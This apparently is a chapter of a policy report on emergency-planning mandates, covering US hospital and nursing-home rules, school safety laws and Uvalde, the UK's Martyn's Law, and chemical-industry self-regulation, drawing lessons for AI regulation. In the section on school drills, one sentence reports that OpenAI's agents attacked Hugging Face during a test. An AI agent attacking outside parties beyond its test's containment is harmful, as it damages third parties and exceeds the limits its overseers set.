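A Democratic majority will not be enough to make the bill law. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, four more than the Democrats will have. President Trump can also veto the bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers, including up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". A bill that keeps stricter state laws in force is hard to reconcile with that request, so Trahan may have to choose between the stronger version and the one Republicans will support.

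## Emergency plans in hospitals and nursing homes

Since November 2017, hospitals and nursing homes in the United States have had to write an emergency plan, train staff to use it and rehearse it to qualify for payment from Medicare or Medicaid, the two main public health insurance programmes. This planning mandate mostly concerns incident response, which AI developers' plans tend to treat lightly. Researchers have since looked for evidence that nursing homes that comply protect their residents better in a hurricane, and have found none.

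### What Hurricane Katrina exposed

Before 2016, a facility's emergency planning duties depended on its type and who inspected it. Hospitals had to have emergency power and lighting in certain areas, and facilities for emergency gas and water, according to the final rule from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), *Emergency Preparedness Requirements for Medicare and Medicaid Participating Providers and Suppliers* (2016). Some accreditation organisations, private bodies that inspect hospitals against their own standards, also required a risk assessment. Community mental health centres and residential psychiatric facilities for young people had no federal emergency requirements. The Congressional Research Service's *Implementation Date Nears for HHS Emergency Preparedness (EP) Rule* quotes CMS as saying in 2013 that this "regulatory patchwork" fell far short of what was needed.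 The gaps CMS (2016) listed included coordination with other providers, contingency planning and staff training.

Emergency equipment alone does little to guarantee that a hospital can cope with a disaster, as Hurricane Katrina showed in August 2005. At Memorial Medical Center in New Orleans, floodwater surrounded the building after the city's levees failed, and the backup generators stopped about two days after the storm arrived. Staff carried patients through dark, hot stairwells to boats and a helipad, and workers later recovered 45 bodies. The hospital had an emergency plan, but Sheri Fink, a physician and journalist who investigated the deaths, reported that it gave no guidance on a complete power failure or on evacuating when the streets were flooded. Many of the people who died were already gravely ill, so nobody can say how many a better plan would have saved.

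Nursing homes had similar problems. The rules at the time of Katrina concentrated on building codes and fire, and complying with them did not protect residents from abandonment or death during the hurricane, according to *Modernizing federal oversight of nursing home emergency preparedness* (Festa, Alexovitz and colleagues, 2026).

In the eleven years between Katrina and the final rule, the stricter accreditors' practices did not spread to every kind of facility, which is some evidence that encouragement alone was not enough.

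### What the 2016 rule fixes

The rule covers about 72,315 providers and suppliers, from hospitals to dialysis clinics, according to The New York Times' *Health Care Providers Scramble to Meet New Disaster Readiness Rule* (2016). All of them must take an "all-hazards" approach. They have to consider the range of emergencies likely in their area, not only the most familiar one, and plan for needs common to most of those emergencies, such as power, staff and transport.

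The hospital version is section 482.15 of title 42 of the federal regulations. The table shows its four elements as amended in 2019. It is based on ASPR TRACIE's *Hospital (and Transplant Program) Requirements* (2021), a compilation from the health department's preparedness office.

| Element | What the rule fixes | What the hospital decides |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment and plan | A written assessment of the building and the surrounding community; strategies for the risks it identifies; who takes over if leaders are absent; a process for working with officials | Which hazards matter most and how to respond to them |
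| Policies and procedures | Required subjects, including food, water, medicine, alternative energy, tracking of patients and staff, evacuation, and sheltering in place | How much to store, when to leave and where to send patients |
| Communication plan | Contact lists; a main and a backup way to reach staff and emergency agencies; a method for sharing medical records | The equipment and methods |
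| Training and testing | Training for new staff and at least every two years afterwards; two exercises a year; an analysis of each exercise | The scenarios, the form of one exercise and what to change afterwards |

Hospital emergency plans must now cover alternative energy and evacuation, the two subjects missing from Memorial's plan. But a hospital's managers still decide how high a flood to prepare for. The rule dictates where a generator must stand only when a hospital builds or renovates, so an older hospital can leave a badly placed generator where it is until the next renovation.

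The duty to hold exercises is the most prescriptive of the four elements. A hospital must hold two exercises each year. One must be a full-scale exercise with its community or, if none is available, a functional exercise run by the hospital itself. The other can be a mock disaster drill or a tabletop exercise, in which a facilitator leads staff through an invented emergency and asks what they would do. A hospital that has to activate its plan in a real emergency may skip its next full-scale or functional exercise. After every exercise or real event, hospitals must analyse their response and revise the plan as needed.

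CMS expected the rule to cost $373 million in the first year and about $25 million a year afterwards, according to *Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* (2016), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. Across the 72,315 facilities, that averages roughly $5,200 each in the first year and $350 a year after that, although a large hospital would spend far more than a small clinic. CMS estimated that the paperwork alone would take about 3.1 million hours. It described the benefits but did not quantify them, and GAO reviewed whether CMS had followed the proper procedure, not whether the rule would work.

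### A generator rule in Florida

In September 2017, two months before facilities had to comply with the federal rule, Hurricane Irma cut the power to the air conditioning at the Rehabilitation Center at Hollywood Hills, a nursing home north of Miami. The home had an emergency plan and a backup generator, but the generator did not run the air conditioning. Staff tried to cool the building with fans and portable units. They did not evacuate until the third day, after residents had begun to die, even though a working hospital was across the street.

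Issa, Ramadugu and colleagues (2018), in *Deaths Related to Hurricane Irma*, counted the storm's victims for the CDC, the US public health agency. According to a correction, *Erratum* (2019), 14 of the 17 people who died from heat lived in one Florida nursing home that had no power for several days. The CDC does not name the home, but the description fits Hollywood Hills.

The new federal rule might not have prevented these deaths. It requires a nursing home to have alternative energy to keep temperatures safe, but it does not say for how many hours. HHS OIG, the health department's inspector general, notes that a home can evacuate its residents instead. Hollywood Hills could have written a plan to evacuate if the building grew too hot, then waited too long to carry it out.

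Florida's governor removed that choice by emergency order within days of the deaths, and the legislature approved a permanent version in 2018. Nursing homes and assisted living facilities must have enough backup power and fuel to keep residents in areas no warmer than 81°F (27°C) for at least 96 hours after the electricity fails. An inspector can check this by measuring the fuel and switching on the generator, without judging whether a written strategy is sensible.

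Research on hurricanes supports Florida's choice of target. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations Among Florida Nursing Home* (Skarha, Gordon and colleagues, 2021) studied 54,095 residents, more than half of whom lost power in Hurricane Irma. Residents who lost power had higher odds of dying within a week and within a month. *Vulnerable Older Adults in Disasters* (Peterson, Dosa and D'Antonio, 2020) reports that in earlier Gulf Coast hurricanes, evacuating nursing home residents was linked to more illness and death than sheltering them in place. A home that can stay cool may not have to evacuate.

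These studies show that losing power is dangerous, but they do not show whether homes with the generators Florida requires had fewer deaths. A generator rule also addresses only power loss, so it does not help a home that floods or that too few staff can reach. Florida could write such a specific rule because it knew exactly which failure it wanted to prevent, and temperature is easy to measure.

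### The 2019 relaxation

CMS loosened the federal rule less than two years after facilities had to start complying with it. The agency explained the changes in the Federal Register (2019), and they took effect that November.

| Requirement | 2016 rule | Since November 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the emergency programme | Every year | Every two years, except in nursing homes |
| Refresher training | Every year | Every two years, except in nursing homes |
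| Exercises at hospitals and other inpatient facilities | Two a year | Two a year, with more choice over the form of one |
| Exercises at most outpatient facilities | Two a year | One a year |
| Record of efforts to contact emergency officials | Required | Not required |

The agency wanted to reduce costs and give facilities more flexibility. It thought annual training might be unduly burdensome, and some facilities complained of having to review procedures that had not changed. CMS still expected facilities to update a plan sooner if staff changed or an exercise revealed a problem. CMS (2019) forecast savings of about $800 million a year from the whole package, which also covered many subjects unrelated to emergencies.

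CMS had wanted to relax the schedule for nursing homes too, but residents' advocates objected strongly, arguing that staff turnover is high, that a home's residents and local transport companies can change a great deal in two years, and that recent disasters had shown nursing homes to be badly prepared. CMS agreed that residents depend heavily on staff in an emergency and kept annual reviews and training for those homes. More frequent reviews are reasonable where turnover is high, because plans go out of date faster there. But neither the old schedule nor the new one was based on evidence about outcomes. Festa and colleagues write that the nursing home standards assume compliance protects residents, and that this assumption went untested for a decade.

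Under the last change in the table, facilities must still have a process for cooperating with emergency officials, but they no longer have to record their attempts to contact those officials. Some commenters warned that these records were the only way for a state agency to verify that a facility had made the effort. CMS replied that the requirement to have a process remained. But a facility can meet that requirement with a short written description, which doesn't show that it tried to contact anyone.

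### Who reads the plan

CMS contracts with 52 state survey agencies to inspect nursing homes. The agencies check 26 emergency requirements, usually alongside an inspection of fire safety or general care. CMS (2019) reminded facilities that a nursing home or hospital that fails to comply can lose its right to participate in Medicare. Most could hardly survive that, but expelling a hospital would also harm the patients who depend on it, so CMS has good reason to use lesser penalties whenever it can.

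In August 2021, before Hurricane Ida, seven Louisiana nursing homes evacuated to the same temporary shelter, a warehouse that became overcrowded and unsanitary. State officials confirmed five residents' deaths by early September, and the inspector general later put the number at seven. The state agency said afterwards that the seven homes had followed the emergency requirements and had no planning deficiencies in their previous three inspections. It also said that it had not been responsible for assessing the contents of their plans, and that it was unclear who was.

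HHS OIG's *State Survey Agencies Need Additional Guidance to Assess Nursing Home Emergency Preparedness* (2025) uses this case to explain a wider problem with inspections. Investigators surveyed all 52 agencies and read CMS's inspection instructions. For 25 of the 26 requirements, at least one instruction specified which information to collect but not how to assess it. When checking exercises, inspectors mostly ask managers to describe who took part and to produce the paperwork. The instructions do not require them to check whether the home's analysis found the real gaps or whether the home then fixed them, so a home could pass after a poor exercise by writing that it went well.

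Better instructions would not be enough if inspectors lacked the knowledge to use them. Fourteen agencies said they struggled to find or keep staff with expertise in emergencies, and CMS does not require inspectors to have this expertise when they are hired. One agency said it had neither the preparation nor the experience to judge a plan's quality.

Nearly half of the agencies did more than CMS asked, such as sharing information with local emergency planners. An official who saw several plans together might notice that seven homes intended to use the same building, even if each plan looked adequate on its own. CMS accepted the inspector general's recommendations to tell inspectors how to assess a plan's contents and to encourage agencies to share information, but the HHS OIG website lists both recommendations as unimplemented.

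### Equipment that does not match the paperwork

The number of deficiencies found depends heavily on what inspectors examine. *Nursing Homes Reported Wide-Ranging Challenges Preparing for Public Health Emergencies and Natural Disasters*, a 2023 HHS OIG report, found that most nursing homes met the federal emergency requirements. The investigators also asked about 49 practical activities that those requirements do not spell out, and an estimated 77% of homes reported difficulties preparing to meet residents' needs, most often with finding staff during an emergency and transporting residents in an evacuation.

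A later audit examined equipment as well as records. For HHS OIG's *Most Nursing Homes Throughout the United States Do Not Have Adequate*, auditors visited 100 sampled homes, according to LeadingAge's *OIG Contends Nursing Homes Lack Adequate Reliable Emergency Power Systems*, a summary from an association of care providers. The audit, released in April 2026, found problems at 72 of them. From these results, the inspector general estimated that 73% of American nursing homes have inadequate or unreliable emergency power. About 53% maintain their generators poorly, 39% have generators that do not supply enough of the building's circuits, and 10% have generators at least 40 years old.

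The inspector general blamed a shortage of resources and frequent turnover among managers and staff, which a home can't solve by rewriting its plan. These problems also suggest that a specific rule like Florida's would need regular equipment checks, because a generator that met the standard when the home bought it can fail after years of neglect.

### Compliance and what happens to residents

These counts don't show whether residents are safer. Measuring that is difficult, partly because official death tolls miss many of the people a disaster kills. When a frail person dies two weeks after a hurricane, a doctor may well record a natural cause. *Association Between Exposure to Hurricane Irma and Mortality and Hospitalization in Florida Nursing Home Residents* compared deaths after the storm with those in 2015. It found 262 additional deaths among nursing home residents within 30 days, more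 than twice the 123 hurricane deaths the CDC reported for Florida's whole population.

The most direct test of compliance is *Federal inspection timing, not compliance, associated with nursing home post-disaster outcomes* (Festa, Alexovitz and colleagues, 2025), which followed 56,825 residents of 920 nursing homes in the path of Hurricane Ian in September 2022. Of the 711 homes inspected in the 16 months before the storm, 309 had at least one deficiency. The researchers weighted the data so that the groups they compared had similar residents, homes and surroundings.

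Residents of homes with deficiencies fared no worse than the others. Their risk of dying within 30 days was 1% lower (95% confidence interval, 14% lower to 15% higher), and their risk of going to hospital was 7% lower (16% lower to 4% higher). In their 2026 review, Festa and colleagues report that the result held even for the homes with the poorest compliance, and that a separate study of Hurricane Michael (2018) also found no link.

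These results cast doubt on the inspection scores, but they do not show that the 2016 rule failed. Every home in the study was subject to the rule, so the study compared homes that passed inspection with homes that did not, and the rule might have improved both. The intervals are also wide enough to include a modest benefit. The researchers counted a home as noncompliant for any deficiency in an inspection that also covers fire safety, so some homes may have failed for reasons that hardly matter in a hurricane.

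Comparing deaths in Irma, just before the deadline, with deaths in Ian, five years later, can't isolate the rule's effect either, because the storms differed in strength and path, and by 2022 Florida also had its generator requirement. All of this evidence is also limited to nursing homes. Hospitals have more doctors and equipment, so their plans might make more or less of a difference.

Festa and colleagues found that residents of the 209 homes not inspected in the previous 16 months had a 12% higher risk of going to hospital after the storm than residents of inspected homes, although their risk of death was about the same. The researchers suggest that managers may prepare better when they expect a visit, and that experienced inspectors may give useful advice that is not reflected in a score. The interval for the 12% figure runs from 1% to 24%, so the true effect could be close to zero.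 Uninspected homes may also differ from the rest in ways the weighting could not remove.

If inspections do help, their timing matters. Festa and colleagues cite research in which nursing homes improved care when they could predict an inspection, then let it decline afterward. Staff shortages at the state agencies have left more than a quarter of American nursing homes overdue for inspection.

The researchers offer several reasons why a good score might mean so little. The standards are pass or fail, so a home that barely passes gets the same result as one that is very well prepared. They cover written plans and fixed equipment but set no benchmark for what a home does during a disaster, such as bringing in extra nurses. Inspectors also give nearly all deficiencies the same low severity grade, so a home has little reason to fix the dangerous ones first.

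Another reason is that the rule leaves the risk assessment to staff who may have no training in it and who have patients to look after. Nursing homes in areas with a high risk of wildfire or hurricane flooding do not comply better than homes elsewhere, and some do worse. After Hurricanes Michael and Ian, evacuated residents of rural homes were more than twice as likely to die as evacuated residents elsewhere, perhaps because ambulances, nurses and suitable places to go were scarce, a problem that a plan cannot easily fix.

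In 2026 CMS introduced a system for inspecting routine care in nursing homes that directs more attention to the homes that pose the greatest risk, but it did not extend the system to emergency preparedness. Festa and colleagues want CMS to do this, with inspections scheduled according to local hazards, graded scores instead of pass or fail, and penalties that reflect how dangerous a deficiency would be in a disaster. Unless the state agencies can hire more inspectors, they will have to visit other homes less often to make time for the riskiest ones.

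## Emergency plans in schools and public venues

Schools offer a better comparison than hospitals, because researchers have few American hospitals to compare with those under the federal emergency rule. Most states require schools to have emergency plans, and most of the others only recommend them. Nearly all school districts have a plan whether or not their state requires one, but auditors who read the plans and question staff find large gaps, even in states that have required plans for more than twenty years.

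### What American states require

No general federal law requires schools to have emergency plans. After a gunman killed 20 children and 6 adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012, four federal departments published a guide to writing these plans, but schools don't have to follow it.

GAO's *Emergency Management* (2016) gives the most detailed account of state rules. It draws on a survey of the education agencies of all 50 states and the District of Columbia, all of which replied. Counting the District as a state, 32 required school districts to have plans, 34 required individual schools to have them, and 25 required both. Ten required neither, although nine of those recommended district plans. By October 2022, at least 44 states and the District required a plan, according to Education Commission of the States' *50-State Comparison* (2022).

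GAO asked officials what their states required, while the Commission read statutes and regulations, so the different methods may explain some of the increase. Reviews of the law can also contain mistakes. NASBE, the association of state boards of education, lists North Dakota as requiring plans, but the statute it quotes says only that a school board "may" develop one.

Most mandates leave much of the content to districts and schools. The Commission found that the most commonly required component was emergency response procedures, which 28 states specified. At least 30 states required schools to involve the police in writing the plan, and at least 45 required safety or security drills. Some states go further, such as Kansas, which also requires annual security training and equipment such as cameras and panic buttons, according to the Kansas State Department of Education's *School Safety Guidelines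 and Requirements*.

Emergency planning laws for schools and public venues mostly cover what to do once an emergency has begun. Child Trends' *The Evolution of State School Safety Laws Since the Columbine School Shooting* found that most laws that states passed after prominent school shootings prepare schools for an attack but do little to prevent one.

### Districts that plan without a mandate

GAO also surveyed a random sample of 573 school districts, of which 403 replied, and estimated that 97% of all districts had an emergency plan. That figure doesn't separate states with a mandate from those without, but it roughly limits how much the two groups could differ. The ten states without a mandate had about 12% of pupils. If they also had about 12% of districts, at least three-quarters of their districts must have had a plan, even if every district without one was in those ten states.

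The table compares what states required of individual schools with what GAO estimated that districts or their schools did.

| Subject | States requiring it of schools | Districts doing it |
|---|---|---|
| Fire exercises | 43 | Almost all |
| Lockdown procedures in the plan | 29 | Almost all |
| Lockdown exercises | 24 | Almost all |
| Help for people with disabilities in the plan | 21 | 69% |
| Keeping the school running after an emergency | 10 | About half |
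| Communication with people who speak little English | 8 | 45% |

Almost all districts practised lockdowns, although fewer than half the states required schools to do so. Districts did less about subjects that few states required them to address. A mandate might have closed those gaps, but legislators and school officials may have thought of the same obvious dangers and overlooked the same people. Some districts had procedures outside their formal plans for disabled people or people with little English.

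Some districts had plans but did not practise them with the people who would have to help. About half of the districts held annual exercises with police and fire officials, and about a quarter had never practised with ambulance services. An estimated 59% had difficulty balancing emergency planning with higher priorities, such as teaching time. A mandate does not give schools more time, and only nine states had provided money for planning in the previous three years.

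A later survey suggests that mandates do matter to districts, but so do resources. *School Emergency Preparedness* (Silvia, Hendrix and colleagues, 2019) reports answers from 2,692 districts, about 20% of those contacted. Of the districts that responded, 98% expected their schools to have a plan, in most cases because state and district rules required it. Larger districts expected more of their schools even after the researchers allowed for differences in state law. Fewer than 53% of districts asked schools to assess the quality or completeness of their plans.

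The researchers then interviewed administrators at 37 schools in districts that had scored well. Some of these schools had no emergency planning team, although their districts believed they had one. Both surveys relied mainly on officials' descriptions of their own arrangements, so they probably make schools look better prepared than they are.

None of these surveys links a state mandate to fewer deaths or injuries. Such a link would be hard to find even if it existed, because serious attacks are rare and states with mandates differ from the others in many ways. Only 4.5% of the districts in Silvia and colleagues' survey had experienced an active-shooter incident in the previous ten years.

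### What auditors found in Arizona

Arizona has required school districts to have emergency plans since 2001, and the plans must meet standards written by two state departments. Auditors visited 47 schools for the Arizona Auditor General's *Arizona School Safety* (2024) and tested their plans against 30 of the standards. Three schools had no plan. None of the other 44 met all 30 standards, and 26 met fewer than half.

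Of the 44 plans, 42 specified who could activate the plan, but far fewer covered less routine problems. Only 10 explained how to help pupils with disabilities or limited English, and only 7 covered emergencies on field trips or before and after school. State law required schools to work with the police and other emergency services on their plans, but some police officials told the auditors that they had only recently learned of the requirement.

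The auditors also checked whether staff could use the plans. Of the 47 schools, 45 trained their full-time teachers, but only 16 of the 37 that used substitute teachers trained the substitutes. Staff at 25 schools could not accurately describe what they had to do in a lockdown. Four schools could show they had held all four lockdown-type drills the state required that year, though the standards did not then require schools to keep records of drills.

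Arizona required schools to have emergency plans but did not monitor compliance, so the requirement was in effect advisory. The two departments that wrote the standards did not check whether schools met them. Neither did the bodies that supervise the state's charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run. The main charter board had believed for 15 years that a plan was best practice, not a legal requirement.

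Some of the poor scores reflect unclear standards. For example, the state required plans to include a master schedule but didn't explain what it should contain, and only 8 of the 44 plans included one. The auditors also used their own judgement to choose schools within larger districts, so the figures may not represent the whole state.

Other states have similar problems. Louisiana has also required plans since 2001, and The Center Square's *Audit finds Louisiana school districts lack adequate emergency plans* (2024) reports that many schools' plans there are inadequate. In Iowa, 88% of districts had emergency procedures but only 10% had "high-quality" plans, according to Security Magazine, and the state did not require districts to submit plans for approval. Most of the other states that Arizona's auditors reviewed did monitor compliance, so Arizona could have too.

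### A plan that passed review in Uvalde

On 24 May 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas. Texas law required every school district to adopt an emergency plan covering many hazards and to audit the safety of its buildings every three years, and Uvalde's district had such a plan. After an earlier school shooting, legislators had strengthened the role of the Texas School Safety Center, a state research centre that reviews the plans.

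In 2020 the Center found that only about 200 of the state's 1,022 districts had a viable active shooter policy. Uvalde was one of the few whose policy the Center accepted.

The policy directed the district's police chief, Pete Arredondo, to take command during an attack. A Texas House investigative committee reported in July 2022 that he did not take command or hand it to anyone else. Nearly 400 officers from many agencies came to the school, and none of their leaders took over. Officers killed the gunman 77 minutes after he entered the building.

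The committee also found failures that began long before the attack. Staff often left doors unlocked or propped them open, against school rules. People at the school knew that the lock on one of the two classrooms the gunman attacked was faulty, but nobody had ordered a repair. Frequent alerts about police chases in the area had made staff less likely to treat a new alert as urgent, and a poor internet connection slowed the alert on the day of the attack.

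The Justice Department's review, published in January 2024, concluded that the police should have treated the gunman as an active shooter and gone in immediately. Instead, they acted as though he had barricaded himself in and there was time to negotiate. The review also criticised the planning, because the school's safety team met infrequently and its annual plan relied on a template with some inaccurate information.

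A reviewer reading the Uvalde policy could see that it named a commander, but not whether he would take command or whether the classroom door would lock. Texas later began sending inspectors to schools unannounced to see whether they could get inside. These inspections directly test one important safeguard, but not how the police would behave. Uvalde is only one case, and it doesn't show that plans are useless. The officers did not follow the most important part of the policy, so the attack is weak evidence of how well the policy would have worked if they had.

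### Drills that can do harm

Drills can reveal problems that a written plan misses. At one school GAO visited, teachers discovered that they had to step into the hallway to lock their classroom doors, which could expose them to an attacker. The school put a magnet over each lock so that a teacher could lock the door from inside by pulling the magnet off.

The Rockefeller Institute's *School Lockdown Drill Dashboard* reports that about 98% of American public schools held lockdown drills in the 2019–20 school year. In a typical lockdown drill, staff lock the classroom doors and pupils stay quiet and out of sight, as they would during an attack. In an active-shooter drill, staff or pupils may also practise how to flee or fight. Some of the administrators Silvia and colleagues interviewed had used real gunshots or held drills without warning. The researchers found little evidence that these methods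 protect anyone.

Jaclyn Schildkraut and colleagues studied lockdown drills in Syracuse, New York, and found that pupils felt better prepared afterwards but less safe. In a 2021 study, Mai ElSherief and colleagues examined social media posts linked to 114 schools in the 90 days before and after active-shooter drills. Signs of depression rose by 39%, and signs of stress and anxiety by 42%. Posts are an indirect measure of mental health. The timing of the drills was also not random, so other events may explain part of the rise.

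Congress asked the National Academies to examine these effects. Their report, *School Active Shooter Drills* (2025), recommends that schools reduce harm by adapting drills to children's ages and past trauma and by avoiding realistic simulations and deception entirely. The National Academies also warn that inconsistent practices can increase anxiety and confusion. The committee's remit did not include whether schools should stop holding active-shooter drills altogether.

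Several states have limited the most frightening methods used in active-shooter drills. Washington restricted live simulations of attacks in 2022, and in 2024 New York prohibited props, actors and simulations that imitate a shooting. Other states are adding drills, including Missouri, which will require pupils as well as teachers to take part in active-shooter drills from the 2026–27 school year, according to ABC 17 News' *Missouri schools and law enforcement agencies lack requirements for active shooter drills*.

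A law that sets only the number of drills leaves a school free to hold harmful ones. Similarly, a law that only requires more AI testing leaves developers free to run tests that endanger outsiders, as happened when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Such a law also needs to address how developers contain their tests.

### The United Kingdom turns advice into a duty

Schools in England are legally required to prepare for some emergencies and are only advised to prepare for others. Fire law requires them to assess fire risk, prepare evacuation procedures and hold drills. In non-statutory guidance, the Department for Education advises schools to have a plan for emergencies such as floods or an intruder. The Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act 2025 will require schools, shops, concert halls and many other places across the United Kingdom to prepare for a terrorist attack.

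The Act is also known as Martyn's Law, after Martyn Hett, one of 22 people a suicide bomber killed at the Manchester Arena in May 2017. His mother, Figen Murray, campaigned for it. Before the Act, the government gave venues advice on terrorism but did not generally require them to follow it. Sir John Saunders, who led the public inquiry into the attack, reported in 2021 that the arena's operator, its security contractor and the transport police had missed opportunities to stop the bomber or reduce the harm. He recommended a legal duty to protect the public.

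In a second report, Saunders found serious failures by the emergency services, even though they had plans and had practised them. Fire crews took more than two hours to reach the arena. An exercise a year earlier had shown that the police officer in charge of the initial response could be overwhelmed, but the force had not fixed the problem. A law that requires exercises also needs to make someone responsible for acting on the results.

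The Act applies different duties to two tiers of premises:

| | Standard tier | Enhanced tier |
|---|---|---|
| People reasonably expected at one time | 200 to 799 | 800 or more |
| Procedures | Evacuation, moving people to safety inside, lockdown and communication | The same |
| Measures to make an attack harder | None required | Appropriate measures, such as bag searches, cameras or vehicle checks |
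| Documents | No duty to send a plan to the regulator | A record of procedures and measures, sent to the regulator |
| Maximum fine | £10,000 | £18 million or 5% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |

Places of worship, childcare providers and some educational premises stay in the standard tier even if they can expect 800 or more people, according to ProtectUK, the government's counter-terrorism advice service. A large secondary school will therefore need to prepare its staff for an attack, but the Act won't require it to install cameras or search bags. Everyone responsible for premises in either tier must notify the Security Industry Authority, which will enforce the law.

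The duties apply only "so far as is reasonably practicable", so a village hall doesn't need the same arrangements as a department store. The Home Office's *Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act 2025 statutory guidance* tries to clarify the limits by using "must" for legal requirements, "should" for strongly recommended practice and "could" for optional suggestions. This helps small venues tell duties from advice, which Arizona's charter schools could not easily do. DLA Piper's *Home Office guidance under the spotlight* (2026) argues that the guidance still leaves larger venues unsure how far their duty to put protective measures in place extends, and what counts as the "immediate vicinity" of a building.

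The main dispute in Parliament was over the cost to small venues. The government's 2023 draft bill would have covered premises with a capacity of 100 or more. The House of Commons Home Affairs Committee doubted that this was proportionate and saw too little evidence that the bill would reduce the threat at smaller venues. The government raised the threshold to 200 in the bill it introduced in 2024. It estimated that the bill would cost a standard-tier venue an average of about £330 a year, mostly in staff time, and an enhanced-tier venue about £5,000 a year.

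Even £330 may be significant for a volunteer-run hall, and the hall's chance of being attacked is tiny. Supporters of the law could answer that nobody knows which venue a terrorist will choose, and that the same evacuation and lockdown procedures may help in other emergencies. The cost is low partly because the standard tier does not require physical defences, which would be far more expensive.

The Act became law on 3 April 2025, but its main duties won't take effect until at least April 2027 (Withers, *Home Office issues statutory guidance clarifying scope of the Terrorism (Protection of*, 2026). The security minister, Jarvis, published the guidance a year before that date so that venues could prepare (*Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act 2025*, 2026). Until the duties begin, a venue that ignores the guidance faces no penalty under the Act.

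## Accident prevention plans at chemical plants

American chemical companies plan for accidents under two overlapping systems. Responsible Care, a voluntary code run by their trade association, dates from the late 1980s. The federal Risk Management Program has been compulsory since 1999 for plants that hold large amounts of dangerous substances. Only some companies joined the code, and only some states passed their own planning laws, so economists have been able to compare plants covered by each with plants that were not. In the code's early years, members' plants had fewer accidents than similar plants outside it but released more pollution. Plants under the state laws cut their releases more than other plants did.

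### A code without penalties

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. As King and Lenox explain in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so one careless firm could damage every firm's reputation.

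The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, launched Responsible Care in 1988, and its members ratified it in October 1989. Membership in the association is voluntary, but every member must adopt the code. The original version had six sets of rules with more than 100 management practices. The rules on accidents require members to assess what could go wrong, write an emergency response plan, train their employees and tell the surrounding community about the risks, according to *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006).

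The code required companies to take certain actions but set no targets for results. It called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much, so, as King and Lenox point out, a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Members graded their own progress each year. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so by the time of the study, and a member of its board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". One reason for the weak enforcement was antitrust law, which often limits how far competitors can punish each other for breaking a shared agreement. An AI industry body that tried to discipline its members could face the same problem.

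Members had promised to make their safety and environmental policies public. In 1992 a campaign group, the Public Interest Research Group, called 192 participating plants and asked nine questions about those policies. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58% responded, and that only 17% of those answered all nine. The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996. When the group repeated its experiment two years later, only 25% of the plants were willing and able to share the information.

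### Members polluted more

King and Lenox studied federal records of toxic releases from 1987 to 1996 at 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's total with the total expected for a plant of its size in the same industry.

Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join Responsible Care, as were larger and better-known companies. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. But that method relies only on firms that joined or left during the period, and most members had belonged from the start. So King and Lenox are more confident that Responsible Care did not speed up improvement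 than that it slowed improvement down.

The industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so members were not necessarily polluting more. King and Lenox suggest that the code may even have helped non-members more, by directing public attention to them.

Comparing members with non-members is difficult because companies choose whether to join. A company that expects trouble over its pollution may join for protection, and it would then look worse than non-members regardless of the code's effect. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) addresses this with instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a company joins but should not directly affect pollution at a given plant. One of these instruments was the characteristics of the company's other plants.

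Their data covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the code. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so members were roughly four years behind where they would otherwise have been.

King and Lenox suggest that a safety code might make things worse if outsiders cannot see how well each company performs, because membership makes careless companies look like careful ones. A company can then relax because the code's reputation protects it from criticism. A published AI safety plan could have the same effect if nobody can check whether the company follows it.

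### Members had fewer accidents

The same two economists found a much more favourable result for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3%. This implies about 4.3 accidents per 100 plants without the code and 1.3 with it. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a presentation of the research, describes reportable accidents as those that kill at least one person or put three in hospital.

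The size of the effect depends heavily on the method. When the researchers instead matched members with similar non-members, they found a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter of the first estimate. Even the smaller reduction would save $180 million a year.

The larger estimate uses government pressure over pollution to explain why companies joined. If that pressure also made managers more careful about safety, the method would wrongly attribute some of its effect to the code. The researchers also estimate that accidents involving process safety or breaches of the code fell by 5.75 per 100 plants. It is hard to see how these could have fallen by more than accidents of all kinds, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

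The two results make sense together if companies mainly do what benefits them, as the theory of planning mandates predicts. An explosion can destroy a company's equipment, injure its workers and stop production, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. Li and colleagues likewise suggest that plants may follow safety rules without outside pressure because doing so is in their interest.

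### Outside certification

The data in both 2013 studies end in 2001, before the association required independent checks. The association approved third-party certification in June 2002 and made it compulsory from 2005. Members had to complete their first certification by the end of 2007 and renew it every three years.

Li and colleagues tested whether this reduced accidents, using data from 1,460 plants between 1995 and 2010. They compared the change in accidents at members' plants after 2005 with the change at similar plants outside the code and found no statistically significant difference. Membership itself no longer reduced accidents significantly in this period either. The researchers suggest that the code may have helped only in its early years, or that other companies had caught up.

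Certification seems to have done more to reduce pollution. Li and colleagues cite a companion study by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), which found that after certification began, members reduced their pollution relative to non-members by more than they had raised it before. If both findings are right, outside checks helped most where companies had the least reason of their own to improve. That is an argument for the annual audits that California's legislators removed from SB 53.

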